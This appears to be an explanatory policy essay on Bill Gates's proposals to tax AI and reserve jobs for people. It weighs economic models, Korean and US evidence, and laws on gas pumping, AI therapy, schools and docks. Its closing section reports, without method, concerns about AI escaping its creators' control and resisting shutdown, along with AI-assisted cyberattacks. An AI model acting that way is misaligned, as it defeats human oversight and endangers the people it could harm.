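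Using an economic model, Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that an automation tax of 10.15 percent would raise employment across the economy by 1.14 percent, equivalent to about 1.8 million American jobs today, and reduce output by 0.1 percent. Under the tax, firms automate a task only when doing so cuts its cost by more than 10.15 percent. Output falls only slightly because the tax blocks only the least useful automation, which displaces people but saves firms little money.

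The Tax Foundation illustrates this argument with the supermarket self-checkout, which takes over a cashier's task. It objects that the argument leaves out the productive work cashiers can do instead. Acemoglu and colleagues do allow workers to move to other tasks, but they assume that frictions in the job market already keep employment too low.

Their estimate is more doubtful for current AI. They based it on the tax system and technology of the 2010s and assumed that the advantage of machines over people changes gradually from one task to the next, so that for many tasks the two cost about the same. If AI can do most office tasks for a tenth of the wage, few of those tasks will be that close in cost, and a 10 percent tax will save far fewer jobs than they estimated.

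### When economic models support a robot tax

Diamond and Mirrlees's argument against taxing machines assumes that the government can tax each kind of work separately. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles drop that assumption in *Should Robots be Taxed?* (2017). In their model, robots replace workers in routine jobs, such as clerks, and make workers in non-routine jobs, such as engineers, more productive. The government can see how much people earn but not which kind of worker they are.

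Suppose a clerk earns $20 an hour and an engineer earns $100. The clerk makes $800 in a 40-hour week, which the engineer can make in eight hours. If the government gives generous support to people who earn $800 a week, engineers might cut their hours to qualify, and this limits how much the government can offer clerks. A robot tax raises the pay of clerks relative to engineers. If the clerk earns $21 an hour and the engineer $95, the engineer has to work almost nine hours to match the clerk's weekly income. Cutting back becomes less attractive, so the government can afford to give clerks more.

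The best tax in their model balances this benefit against the waste from using too few robots. It is 7 percent in the first decade, 3 percent in the second, 1 percent in the third and zero after that. It falls to zero because people in the model choose an occupation before they start work and can't change later. Older clerks, who chose before robots were cheap, need help, but permanent support would encourage young people to choose jobs that robots are taking over. The temporary tax resembles Gates's idea of protecting workers until they retire. Guerreiro and colleagues also point out that the government would have to keep its promise to end the tax, even though it would be tempted in every later decade to help that decade's clerks too.

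They would tax robots for a different reason than Gates, who wants to replace the tax revenue from lost jobs. In their model, automation makes the economy grow and raises total revenue, so there is no loss to replace. Revenue may still grow too slowly to cover public spending. In *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026), Bastani, Graetz and colleagues modeled the 27 countries of the European Union and found that automation raised tax revenue by less than it raised output. When output grew by 12 percent and public services grew with demand, budget deficits widened by almost one percentage point of output.

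*Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (Costinot and Werning, 2022) also assumes that the government can't tax each kind of worker differently, but it doesn't need to specify which jobs robots do. It shows that the best tax can be calculated mainly from how robots change wages at each level of income, which it estimates using Acemoglu and Restrepo's findings on American wages. The best tax is between 1 and 3.7 percent of a robot's value, according to *Should we tax robots?* (Dizikes, 2022), an MIT article on the published study. Werning said that people who want a steep robot tax are "qualitatively right, but quantitatively off."

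The best tax rate may also fall as robots spread, even if inequality keeps rising, because each additional robot may affect wages less than earlier ones did. Applying the method to AI would require similar measurements of its effect on wages, and there is still little evidence on that.

The argument could also reverse if AI replaces well-paid programmers while helping less skilled workers do more, because taxing it would then raise the pay of people who already earn more. Uwe Thuemmel's *Optimal Taxation of Robots* found that the best policy could be either a tax or a subsidy. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* supports a tax once people in cognitive jobs start to consider manual ones, which may happen when AI can replace people across enough cognitive tasks.

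*Optimal Taxation in the Automation Era* (2026) models the US economy after it has fully adjusted to automation. In its main case, the best robot tax is zero and the best tax on capital income is small. This result is compatible with the temporary tax that Guerreiro and colleagues support, because the workers their tax helps have retired by the time the economy has adjusted. Bastani and his co-authors also cite recent work by Kleven and Zidar, who conclude that automation calls for more progressive taxes on wages. Such taxes can help low earners without anyone having to define a robot.

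### Taxing the harm to other firms

Falk and Tsoukalas would tax automation for a different reason, the sales that other firms lose when displaced workers spend less. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) gives a formula for the share of tasks that each firm automates:

*α* = (*s* − *τ* − *ℓ*/*N*) ÷ *k*

Here *s* is what a firm saves by automating one task, *τ* is the tax on doing so, and *ℓ* is the loss to all firms together. *N* is the number of firms, so *ℓ*/*N* is the automating firm's share of the loss. *k* measures how quickly automating further tasks becomes more expensive.

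Suppose ten firms can each save $10,000 per task, the total loss is $6,000, and *k* is $20,000. Without a tax, each firm considers only its own $600 share of the loss and automates 47 percent of its tasks. A tax of $5,400 per automated task, equal to the loss to the other nine firms, cuts this to 20 percent. But if AI gets cheaper and the saving rises to $25,000, firms automate 95 percent of their tasks even with the tax. Such a tax doesn't preserve jobs when the savings are much larger than the damage to other firms.

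### What happened when governments changed the price of machines

No country has taxed AI in a way that would show the effect on jobs. The closest American evidence comes from tax breaks that made equipment cheaper. Since 2002, Congress has repeatedly let firms deduct more of the cost of equipment in the first year. If machines mostly replaced people, the places that benefited most from these tax breaks should have lost jobs.

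Garrett, Ohrn and Suárez Serrato compared counties whose industries benefited a lot from the faster write-offs with counties whose industries benefited little. According to Acemoglu and colleagues' summary, investment in the first group rose by 3.3 percent and employment by 2 percent, but wages didn't change. Some of those jobs may have come from other counties. However, E. Mark Curtis and colleagues found that individual factories that benefited also hired more people but didn't raise wages. Cheaper equipment let these factories expand, and they needed people to run the new machines.

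Yoon (2017) reported in *Korea takes first step to introduce 'robot tax'* that South Korea's new government planned to reduce a tax break for firms that invested in automation. Newspapers called the policy a robot tax, although it never taxed robots. From 2018, the credit fell from 5 to 3 percent of the purchase price for medium-sized firms and from 3 to 1 percent for large ones, while small firms kept their 7 percent credit. A $100,000 robot effectively cost medium-sized and large firms $2,000 more.

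Braun (2026) studied the effects of Korea's reduction of the tax credit in *Essays on the real Effects of Taxation*, a doctoral dissertation that includes joint work with four other researchers. Korean industries installed about 30 percent fewer robots than expected based on the same industries in Japan. This is a very large response to a price increase of about 2 percent. A 2019 slump in memory chips, which hit Korea especially hard, may have contributed, since electronics firms buy many robots. But within Korea, too, robot installations fell more in industries where more firms lost part of the credit.

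The effect on jobs was much smaller. Employment at the affected firms rose by about 2 percent compared with firms that kept the full credit, a difference that could be due to chance. Firms with easy access to money increased their staff by about 4 percent, but their total spending on staff didn't rise significantly, which suggests that they mostly hired people for lower-paid jobs. Firms short of money cut their investment sharply and hired no extra staff. Braun also describes a study by Kang and colleagues, which found that employment rose 3.8 percent at mid-sized firms, along with lower earnings per worker.

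South Korea also raised its minimum wage by 16 percent in 2018. This may have hurt hiring most at small firms, many of which kept the full credit and so were in the comparison group. Hiring at the affected firms could therefore have looked better by comparison even if the credit had stayed the same.

The American and Korean results can both be right, because the American tax break covered most kinds of equipment, including machines that need operators, while the Korean credit was specifically for automation. A token tax would be as broad as the American policy, since programmers and students would pay it as well as firms replacing staff. If AI mostly helps people work, the American evidence suggests that taxing it would reduce employment. The Korean evidence is more relevant if AI mostly works alone, but it showed at most a small gain in jobs.

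### Defining robots and measuring AI

The Korean researchers used an international standard that defines an industrial robot as a reprogrammable, multipurpose machine that can move along at least three axes. This definition works for counting factory robots, but a tax based on it would be easy to avoid. A manufacturer could sell a machine with only two axes. Self-checkouts and chatbots wouldn't count, although both can do work that people used to do.

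South Korea had an easier problem because it was reducing a benefit. It could publish a list of eligible equipment, and firms that wanted the credit had a reason to show their machines were on it. With a tax, the same firms would try to prove that their machines were something else. Congress could copy the Korean approach by ending expensing for a list of automation equipment. This would add about $1,140, or 1.9 percent, to the cost of the $60,000 machine in the earlier example, almost the same as the Korean change. But it would not affect AI that offices rent by the token.

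AI is harder to define than a robot. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) asks whether the electricity behind a search engine counts as AI use if people's searches later help train a model. Lawmakers also have to decide whether to tax the developer, the company that uses the model, or the owner of the data center. Faivre and Cen still think a tax could be easier to enforce than many other AI rules, because governments already have auditors and firms already know how to file tax returns.

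Irwin and colleagues argue that a token tax is better than other robot taxes because it follows actual use and auditors can check it. Sellers already count tokens to bill customers. But the count doesn't measure how much work the AI has done. Suppose one model solves a problem with 2,000 tokens at $15 per million, and another needs 20,000 tokens at $1.50 per million. Either way, the same result costs three cents. A tax of $1 per million tokens would add 0.2 cents to the first answer and two cents to the second, penalizing the model with cheaper tokens even though both did the same work.

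*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) rejects taxes on the number of tokens for this reason. It instead discusses a tax of about 3 percent on model revenue, suggested by Dave Friedman, a critic of token taxes. That tax would be the same for both answers. It would still be hard to apply to AI that nobody sells. When a software company replaces its support staff with its own model, there is no bill to tax, so the tax office would have to estimate what an outside customer would have paid.

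### How firms could avoid the tax

A firm can also avoid buying tokens by running an open-weight model on its own computers. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the tax rate. Suppose a firm spends $3 million a year on AI that does the work of 500 people. A 3 percent tax would cost the firm $90,000, probably less than the salary of one engineer to run its own system. A 100 percent tax would cost $3 million, enough to pay for servers and a team to maintain them. The House bill covers some of these firms, but their motives would be hard to prove.

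Few firms would bother to avoid a low tax on AI, but it would hardly affect their decisions to automate. A tax high enough to stop firms from replacing the $60,000 employee with the $6,000 AI would lead almost any firm to look for a way to avoid it.

Moving work abroad creates a similar problem. Palmer Luckey, founder of the defense company Anduril, has argued that an American AI tax would make untaxed foreign models more attractive and require surveillance to enforce. A tax on sales would also cover tokens bought from a foreign company, but an insurer could hire a company in Ireland to process its claims with AI there. The insurer would be buying a finished service, and the invoice might not mention tokens. The United States could tax imported services too, but it would need to know how much AI went into them.

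Robots are easier to tax because they are physical and stay in a particular place. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* finds that a robot tax would therefore be hard to avoid, though it treats the tax as a supplement to others. The tax would be hard to avoid on robots already in a factory, but a carmaker choosing where to build its next plant can put the robots in Mexico. American workers would then also lose the jobs that come with the plant.

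### Separating AI that replaces workers from AI that helps them

An ideal tax would fall only on AI that replaces people. Acemoglu and colleagues' automation tax does this in theory by applying only to tasks that people are relatively good at. A tax on tokens can't make this distinction, because a paralegal who uses AI to check contracts might use the same model and the same number of tokens as a law firm that has replaced its paralegals.

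Taxing both AI that helps workers and AI that replaces them can hurt the workers the tax is supposed to protect. Suppose a firm spends $6,000 a year on AI that lets a paralegal do $10,000 more work. A 7.65 percent tax on that spending would take $459 of the firm's $4,000 gain, leaving it slightly less reason to hire another paralegal with the same tools. A firm that spent the same amount on AI to replace its paralegals would also pay $459, but it wouldn't rehire any of them.

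Lawmakers could charge a higher rate on AI that works without supervision, but firms would then have a reason to pay someone just to approve whatever the AI does. *The AI Layoff Trap* suggests that records of what firms buy could make automation easier to observe. A large order for customer-service AI followed by a fall in support staff would be a strong clue, but it wouldn't show whether the AI caused the fall or the firm had lost customers.

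### Who would end up paying

AI companies can pass some of a tax on to their customers, and how much depends partly on competition. A company whose customers can easily switch to a free model will find it hard to raise prices, while one with a much better product can pass on more of the tax. Firms that buy the AI may in turn charge their own customers more.

Some of the cost of an AI tax can fall on workers who have nothing to do with AI. Suárez Serrato and Zidar, whom Acemoglu and colleagues cite, studied how changes in business taxes affected American counties and estimated that workers bore 35 percent of the cost. A tax on AI sales could have a different effect, but shareholders would not necessarily pay all of it.

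The long-run effect of a tax on workers depends largely on how easily investors can move their money. In Bastani and colleagues' main model, investors can put their money anywhere and expect the same return everywhere. Automation then raises wages, because new investment keeps coming until its returns are no better than elsewhere, and workers receive part of the gain. A tax on machines can't permanently lower what investors earn in this model, because they respond by investing less, which leaves workers with fewer machines and lower pay.

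When Bastani and colleagues instead assume a fixed number of machines, automation lowers wages and the gains go to the machines' owners. The owners can't avoid a tax by investing less, so they would bear most of it. AI may be closer to this case while advanced chips and electricity for data centers are scarce, and closer to the first case once suppliers have had years to build more. If so, a tax on AI would take more from investors in its early years and more from workers and customers later.

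## What happens when work is reserved for people by law

An employer can pay a tax on AI and still automate a job, but a law that reserves the job for people forbids this, however cheap the machine becomes. Gates calls this "Human Reserved". The name is new, but legislators and unions have kept machines out of particular jobs for decades, and economists have measured what some of those rules cost.

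### Pumping gas in New Jersey and Oregon

New Jersey has banned drivers from filling their own tanks since 1949. Irving Reingold, a station owner, had used self-service to undercut rivals who charged 21.9 cents a gallon, according to R Street Institute's *Jersey strong…but not strong enough to pump gas*. Larger stations then petitioned for a ban, citing safety and jobs, according to Knee Regulatory Research Center's *The Odd Staying Power of NJ Filling Station Attendants* (2026). Oregon passed its own ban in 1951. Pumps were riskier then, so the safety argument may have been sound. They have improved since, but New Jersey has kept its ban and is now the only state with one.

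In January 2018, Oregon began allowing drivers in rural counties to pump their own gas. In a summary for the Cato Institute, Vitor Melo compared daily prices at stations in those counties with prices where self-service was still banned. Gas became 4.4 cents a gallon cheaper in the counties that allowed self-service.

New Jersey drivers buy roughly 4 billion gallons a year. If the ban adds 4.4 cents to the price of each gallon, it costs them $176 million a year, or about $25,000 for each of the state's 7,000 or so attendants. A full-time attendant on $16 an hour earns about $33,000 a year. Melo expects a larger effect in New Jersey because labor costs more there. But a former head of the state's station owners' association predicted 15 cents a gallon, which would come to about $86,000 per attendant. That is hard to believe when attendants earn so much less.

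The bans on self-service gas do seem to have created jobs. In *Self Service Gas and Taxes* (2012), the Oregon Office of Economic Analysis calculated that the state's gas stations employed about 2,400 more people than they would have at neighboring Washington's rate, a quarter of the stations' workforce. This figure is rough because the two states may differ for other reasons. The office put the effect on prices at a few cents. One economist, Scott (2007), concluded in *Fill'er Up* that the bans made good sense.

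Monmouth University's *The Pumping Predicament* describes a poll in which 60 percent of New Jersey voters wanted to keep the state's ban on self-service gas. A slight majority would accept self-service if every station still had to offer full service. Oregon adopted a similar compromise in 2023. In its more populous counties, stations can open up to half their pumps to self-service but must offer an attendant at the same price.

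### Therapists and teachers

In August 2025, Illinois barred companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, therapists can use AI for scheduling, billing and notes. They can't let it hold therapeutic conversations, detect emotions or make treatment decisions on its own, though it may draft a plan for them to review. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000. The state chapter of the National Association of Social Workers backed the bill. The state regulator said in *Gov Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (IDFPR, 2025) that the law would protect both patients and the jobs of thousands of providers.

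Nevada passed a similar law in 2025. Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont followed in 2026, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (2026). Tennessee's law is narrower than the rest and bans only AI that poses as a qualified mental health professional. Utah has instead made agreements with companies that use AI to renew prescriptions and provide psychiatric care. Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026) reports that Utah's medical licensing board called in April for the prescription pilot's immediate suspension.

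These laws are too new to have produced good evidence on patients' health or therapists' jobs, but a clinical trial suggests that a ban could deprive some patients of a helpful treatment. In 2025, Michael Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth reported that depressed patients who used a therapy chatbot called Therabot saw their symptoms fall by about half, on average. They compared it with a waiting list, so they didn't show that it works as well as a therapist, but many patients get only a waiting list. Reason Foundation's *Nevada's ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* similarly argues that Nevada could be denying residents a safe and effective treatment.

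The Illinois law exempts self-help resources that don't claim to offer therapy. So someone who can't find a therapist can probably still confide in a general chatbot, which may have had less clinical testing than Therabot.

California's AB 2148 requires public school staff and contractors to be human ("natural persons") from January 1, 2027. It passed the Assembly 76 to 0 and the Senate 37 to 0, according to CalMatters' *AB 2148* (2026). The original bill would also have let teachers refuse to use any educational software, but small schools objected that they needed such software to record grades and attendance. Legislators narrowed the bill because of concerns about how it would work in practice, according to Local News Matters' *New California law ensures K-12 students are being taught by humans* (2026).

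The California Federation of Teachers supported the original bill, telling legislators that technology had replaced every teacher at two private schools in the state, according to the California Assembly Committee on Education's *AB 2148* (2026). The final law doesn't cover private schools. It sets no minimum number of teachers for public schools, so a district that used AI to double its class sizes would still comply, although a union contract might prevent that. Illinois has a similar rule for community colleges, which can't use AI as the sole source of instruction.

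### Cranes on the East Coast docks

Dockworkers got their protection by striking. About 45,000 stopped work for three days in October 2024, and automation was the last issue settled, according to Fortune's *Dock workers reach agreement to end strike* (2025). USMX's *Master Contract*, the resulting agreement between port employers and the International Longshoremen's Association, runs until September 30, 2030. Until then, employers can't use fully automated terminals or equipment, which the contract defines as "devoid of human interaction". They also can't load ships with remotely operated cranes.

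Other new technology needs the union's agreement or an arbitrator's ruling. A terminal that breaks the rules owes $10,000 a day, and if it won't admit the violation, the union can withhold labor. Cranes that stack containers in the yard can run partly by themselves, but each new one needs at least one operator when it serves ships and trucks at the same time. Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump* says employers also agreed to add one job per semi-automated crane, though this still leaves fewer jobs than conventional cranes would.

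The ports also have something close to an automation tax. Since 1960, shippers have paid a royalty on containers that union members don't pack or unpack, because containers eliminated much of the work of handling cargo piece by piece. There are now three such royalties, each $1 a ton. Shippers owe $60 on a 20-ton container carried on a full container ship, of which $40 supplements dockworkers' wages and $20 pays for their health care. The royalty let shippers use the new technology and gave workers part of the gain.

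Limits on port automation may not have reduced ports' productivity much so far. The International Transport Forum found that automated ports were "generally not more productive" than conventional ones, according to Hansa's *Case for port automation not entirely convincing* (2021). In GAO's *Port Infrastructure* (2024), port operators agreed that automation can make work safer by keeping people away from machines, but some said it moved containers more slowly.

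The evidence on jobs comes from interested parties. A study paid for by West Coast employers found that automated terminals in Los Angeles and Long Beach processed containers twice as fast. Union-funded researchers responded that the terminals had grown and taken cargo from their neighbors, according to APM Research Lab. They estimated that automation had eliminated nearly 5 percent of about 13,000 jobs, or around 650, SupplyChainBrain reports.

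### What occupational licenses do to prices and wages

About one in four American jobs requires a license, according to Marketplace's *AI pressures professions to accept artificial expertise* (2025). Licenses keep out unqualified people rather than machines, but they are the best-studied way of reserving work by law.

In *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (2023), Morris Kleiner and Evan Soltas compared occupations that some states license and others don't. They found that licensing raised wages and hours but reduced employment. Customers got better service, but the improvement was worth only 80 percent of the increase in price, so a license that added $10 to a bill left them $2 worse off. Higher wages covered only 60 percent of workers' costs for the required training. Licensing reduced the total benefit that workers and customers got from an occupation by 12 percent,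 and workers bore 70 percent of the loss.

These estimates don't cover jobs that every state licenses, such as medicine, where licensing may improve quality more. *Analyzing Occupational Licensing Across Nations* (Hartley and Kleiner, 2026) found that licensed workers earned 6 to 19 percent more than comparable unlicensed workers.

A rule that excludes only machines would avoid some of this damage. It would require no training, and anyone could apply for the job, so a displaced clerk could become a gas station attendant within days, whereas becoming a therapist in Illinois would take her years of study. *Occupational Licensing and Occupational Mobility*, a study from the Boston Fed, treats licenses as an obstacle to changing careers. That is a serious drawback if AI forces many people to do so. In Britain, people are also more likely to enter a licensed occupation if a parent worked in one,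 according to *Occupational licensing, intergenerational occupational persistence and social mobility* (2026).

### Where people want a human

In a 2025 survey covering 940 occupations, Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School tested whether Americans would still want a human if AI did the job better. Many surveys ask about trust in AI instead, which doesn't answer that question. Respondents supported automating 30 percent of the occupations with the AI of the time, and 58 percent when the question described AI that outperformed people and cost less. In about 12 percent of occupations, including caregiving, therapy and spiritual leadership, they rejected automation as morally wrong however good the AI was.

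Experiments on health care also find a preference for people. In 2019, Chiara Longoni and colleagues offered business students a free stress assessment and told all of them it was 82 to 85 percent accurate. Forty percent signed up when a doctor would do the assessment, compared with 26 percent when a computer would do it. In 2025, Matan Rubin and colleagues reported that people found the same AI-written replies more supportive if they believed a person had written them. People can want a human but be unable to tell whether they have one, so they need to be told. Most of the chatbot laws that states passed in the first half of 2026 require this disclosure, according to Manatt Health.

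Gates's example of bad medical news is less clear-cut. In 2023, Bryan Steitz and colleagues published a survey of more than 8,000 people who had looked up test results online. About 96 percent wanted to see results immediately, even if their doctor hadn't seen them yet, and the share was almost as high among those whose results were abnormal. Few of them were learning that they had an incurable disease, and Gates may well be right that a person should deliver that news. But a law that made everyone wait to hear their results from a person would annoy most patients.

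In court, a fair hearing may matter to people as much as having a human judge. For *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia asked about 6,000 Americans to rate the fairness of legal proceedings. Respondents rated human judges as fairer than AI judges, but the gap narrowed when the AI gave the parties a hearing and explained its decision.

The evidence on teaching is thinner. In a Pew survey that California's legislators considered, 25 percent of teachers thought AI tools did more harm than good in schools, and 6 percent thought they did more good than harm. Most saw an equal mix or weren't sure, and the question wasn't about replacing teachers. Greg Kestin and colleagues found in 2025 that Harvard physics students learned more from an AI tutor than in class and felt more engaged. The students were adults who had chosen a demanding course, so the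 study is weak evidence about how seven-year-olds would learn.

### Matching the rule to the reason

If a human is part of the service, the law can reserve the job for people permanently, but it should cover only the part where a human matters, such as telling a patient that an illness is incurable. Where customers can choose, requiring businesses to offer a human, as Oregon does at gas stations, is better than banning the machine. A rule requiring human juries needs no end date, because defendants can't choose among juries, and because a jury gives ordinary citizens a say in whether the state punishes someone, which even a perfectly accurate machine wouldn't do.

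Accountability requires a person who answers for the result. CLEAR's *Licensing questions when AI provides "professional advice"* points out that licensed professionals owe duties to their clients and face discipline if they breach those duties. This supports a rule like the one in Illinois that makes the therapist fully responsible for what AI does, but it doesn't support reserving any particular number of jobs for people.

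The accountable person may also do little more than sign. Alabama, Colorado, Georgia and Minnesota have passed laws against insurers using AI to deny coverage without human review. But in 2023, ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected 300,000 claims over two months with the help of an automated system, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 claims take 100 hours to review, compared with 50,000 hours, or a year's work for 25 people, at ten minutes each.

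Even careful reviewers tend to follow an AI's suggestions. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms with AI suggestions, some deliberately wrong. The most experienced radiologists assessed about 82 percent of the mammograms correctly when the AI was right, but only about 46 percent when it was wrong. A law that relies on human review should therefore give reviewers enough time and the authority to overrule the AI. Regulators could also test reviewers by adding known errors to the cases they check, as airport security does with images of weapons.

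Protecting incomes justifies helping people who already do a job, but not reserving it for those who come later. In 1963, an arbitration board let American railroads eliminate most of the firemen's jobs on diesel freight trains, which had no fire to tend. Firemen with at least ten years' service could generally stay until they left or retired. New Jersey's 1949 ban on self-service gas, by contrast, is still in force, though the careers of everyone who pumped gas then have ended.

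Income protection is also a poor reason to keep people in a job that a machine does more safely, because a government could protect their incomes with payments instead. In 2023 and 2024, California's legislature passed bills, backed by the Teamsters union, that would have required a trained person in heavy driverless trucks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both. Waymo's driverless cars had 85 percent fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than human drivers over 56.7 million miles, according to a 2025 study by Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at the company. Driverless trucks may not do as well. But about 5,500 Americans a year die in crashes involving large trucks, and there are roughly 2.2 million heavy-truck drivers. If driverless trucks halved the deaths, keeping the drivers would mean one more death a year for every 800 jobs.

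If workers mainly need time to adjust, a rule should slow the change and then expire. The dock contract slows automation for six years. The protection may outlast the contract, because the union can strike again in 2030, but employers will at least get to reopen the question. A law without an end date puts the burden on whoever wants to repeal it. Phil Murphy, then governor of New Jersey, said in 2019 that trying to reverse the state's ban on self-service gas would be "political suicide".

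### Competition from places without the rule

New Jersey's ban on self-service gas survives partly because drivers there can't easily get the service from elsewhere. The docks are more exposed to competition because shippers can send cargo through another port. The union's contract covers the coast from Maine to Texas, so no port there can undercut the others by automating fully. Long Beach, on the West Coast, already uses driverless trucks and cranes under a different union's agreement. Chinese ports have gone further, though they can't take over the work of unloading ships in New Jersey. Chris Tang, a supply chain expert, told CBS News that visitors to modern ports in China "hardly see any humans".

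Laws that reserve work for people are harder to enforce against online services. Illinois can fine an AI therapy company that serves its residents, but collecting from a developer overseas would be difficult. Pennsylvania is testing how far a state's power over professions extends within the United States. In May it took legal action against Character Technologies for practicing medicine without a license, after one of the company's chatbots allegedly claimed to be a psychiatrist.

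### What 40 percent would mean

The 40 percent ceiling that Gates gave Axios comes to about 64 million American jobs. The occupations in which people seem most likely to want a human fall far short of that, as rounded figures based on Bureau of Labor Statistics data show:

| Occupation | Jobs in the US (millions) |
|---|---:|
| Home health and personal care aides | 4.3 |
| Teachers, preschool to high school | 4.3 |
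| Registered nurses | 3.4 |
| Social workers, counselors and psychologists | 1.5 |
| Nursing assistants | 1.4 |
| Teaching assistants | 1.4 |
| Childcare workers | 1.0 |
| Doctors | 0.8 |
| **Total** | **18.1** |

Together these occupations make up about 11 percent of American jobs. Even reserving every job that now requires a license would cover only about 40 million, or 25 percent.

The cost depends on how much cheaper machines would be. If each reserved worker cost $25,000 a year more than a machine, reserving 64 million jobs would add $1.6 trillion a year to the nation's costs, about 5 percent of its output. Reserving only the jobs in the table would add about $450 billion. Both figures overstate the loss to society if customers value having a person do the work or if the workers would otherwise have no job.

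Temporary protection could bring Gates closer to his number. About 37 million American workers are 55 or older. Protecting them and everyone in the table would cover about 51 million people, or 32 percent of workers, counting those in both groups once. The government would have to define the older group by date of birth, because if protection began at 55, employers would have a reason to dismiss people at 54. If it protected everyone born before 1972, the youngest would reach 67, the full retirement age for Social Security, in 2038. The reserved share would then fall back to about 11 percent.

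## Whether misuse or loss of control is the greater danger

To deal with unemployment, Gates proposes taxing AI and reserving some jobs for humans. Neither measure would do much about misuse or loss of control, two other dangers he raises in the same interviews.

### How Gates ranks the two dangers

On CNN, Gates called AI "the most dangerous technology humans ever invented" but said fears of it wiping out humanity can be overblown, according to TMZ's *Bill Gates Warns A.I. Is Most Dangerous Technology Ever, Wants Trump Meeting* (2026). He argued that governments regulate cars, planes and medicines, so they shouldn't leave something more dangerous to the companies that make it. These remarks don't show whether he considers misuse or loss of control the greater danger.

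He had been clearer two weeks earlier on NBC's *Meet the Press*, where he said AI was "powerful enough to drive events that cause a billion deaths". He was talking about people with ill intent using the latest AI tools. Osmonbekov (2026), in *'A billion deaths'*, reported that he thinks this "imminent risk" outweighs the longer-term risk of humans losing control of AI. Chen (2026), in *Bill Gates says it's 'completely irresponsible' for AI to not have safeguards*, wrote that he sees bad actors as the "more present danger". A billion people are about an eighth of the world's population, so Gates can fear a catastrophe on that scale and still think talk of extinction is overblown.

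Gates has held roughly this view for years. In a March 2023 essay, he wrote that AI might run out of control, but that the problem was no more urgent than it had been a few months earlier. PC Gamer reported that he later told the podcast *Leading* that the issue was people with ill intent having more powerful AI, "not the AIs getting out of control".

Still, he doesn't dismiss loss of control. In 2023 he signed a one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Talking to Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe, he listed "keeping control of AI in some form" among a few very scary things, along with nuclear war (Entrepreneur's *Bill Gates Says Younger Generations Should Be Worried*). In his August essay, he acknowledges that AI systems already sometimes act in ways nobody intended. The same week, he complained that the industry had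 ignored milestones such as AI escaping its creators' control, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

Gates ranks loss of control second, mainly because he thinks it is further off. Osmonbekov reported that Gates doesn't think AI can yet seize computers and resist attempts to shut it down. But if Gates's own forecasts are right, loss of control may follow misuse by only a few years. In December he told Congress that AI would "soon" be substantially better than people at most tasks, with no limit to how much better it could become. He has also called AI an "intelligent species" that is already smarter than people in many respects, though he said the risk came from people who use it with bad intentions (The Jerusalem Post's *AI could 'kill billions' if used by bad actors, Bill Gates warns*).

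### The case for putting misuse first

People who want to kill on a large scale already exist. In the early 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent years trying to make biological weapons. It had money and trained scientists, but it failed, and in 1995 it used nerve gas instead, killing 13 people on the Tokyo subway. If the cult failed because it lacked expertise, AI that supplies that expertise could make the next such group far more dangerous.

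Gates worries most about bioterrorism. In January he warned that a non-government group might use open source AI tools to design a biological weapon, and called this a greater risk than a natural pandemic, according to GeekWire. By August he put the risk of bioterrorism at about 50 times that of a natural pandemic, Tech Brew reported. In September he told Ezra Klein that AI could already help a bioterrorist kill hundreds of millions of people, and that small groups could now do work that once required a state's resources.

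The factor of 50 makes more sense as a comparison of expected deaths than of how often the two happen. Marco Marani and colleagues estimated in 2021 that a pandemic as severe as COVID-19 has about a 2 percent chance of occurring in any year. If an attack on that scale were 50 times as likely, there would be roughly one a year, and there hasn't been any. For example, a pandemic that would kill 20 million people and has a 2 percent chance of happening in any year has an expected toll of 400,000 deaths a year. An equally likely attack that would kill a billion has an expected toll of 20 million a year, which is 50 times as many. But a 2 percent yearly chance of an attack that kills a billion people would need strong evidence.

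Gates also told Klein that AI "makes nuclear weapons look like nothing". That is an overstatement. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that famine after a full-scale nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people. It is better to compare how many people could start each disaster. Only a few governments can start a nuclear war, and Gates thinks AI is giving comparable power to small groups.

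The evidence on biology is mixed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment backed by more than 30 countries, found that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Those results are a good reason for caution, but they don't show that the models would provide such help.

In mid-2025, Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues tested how much AI helps people with little laboratory experience, giving 153 of them eight weeks to work through a series of biology tasks. About 5 percent of those who could use AI models and the internet completed the core tasks, compared with about 7 percent of those who could use only the internet, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Developers have released much better models since, so the result doesn't settle how much AI helps now. It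 does show that a model can answer questions well without getting a beginner through practical work.

Cyberattacks need no laboratory, and the evidence that AI can help with them is stronger. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Anthropic's model Mythos on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Mythos completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, which no earlier model had done. Nobody was defending the simulated network, so a well-run company would be harder to break into. Osmonbekov reported that Anthropic restricted access to Mythos that month because it could launch cyberattacks.

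Criminals and spies already use AI tools. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude Code to try to break into about 30 organizations. Anthropic said that the AI did most of the work and that the group got into only a few of them.

Restricting one company's model doesn't restrict its competitors' models. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October that open-weight models were six to seven months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity. The Chinese developer Moonshot tried to limit misuse of its Kimi K3.1 Pro by removing material about cyberattacks from its training. The Next Web reported that this cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. That was still well above the 33 percent its predecessor had scored. Anyone has been able to download the new model since November 4.

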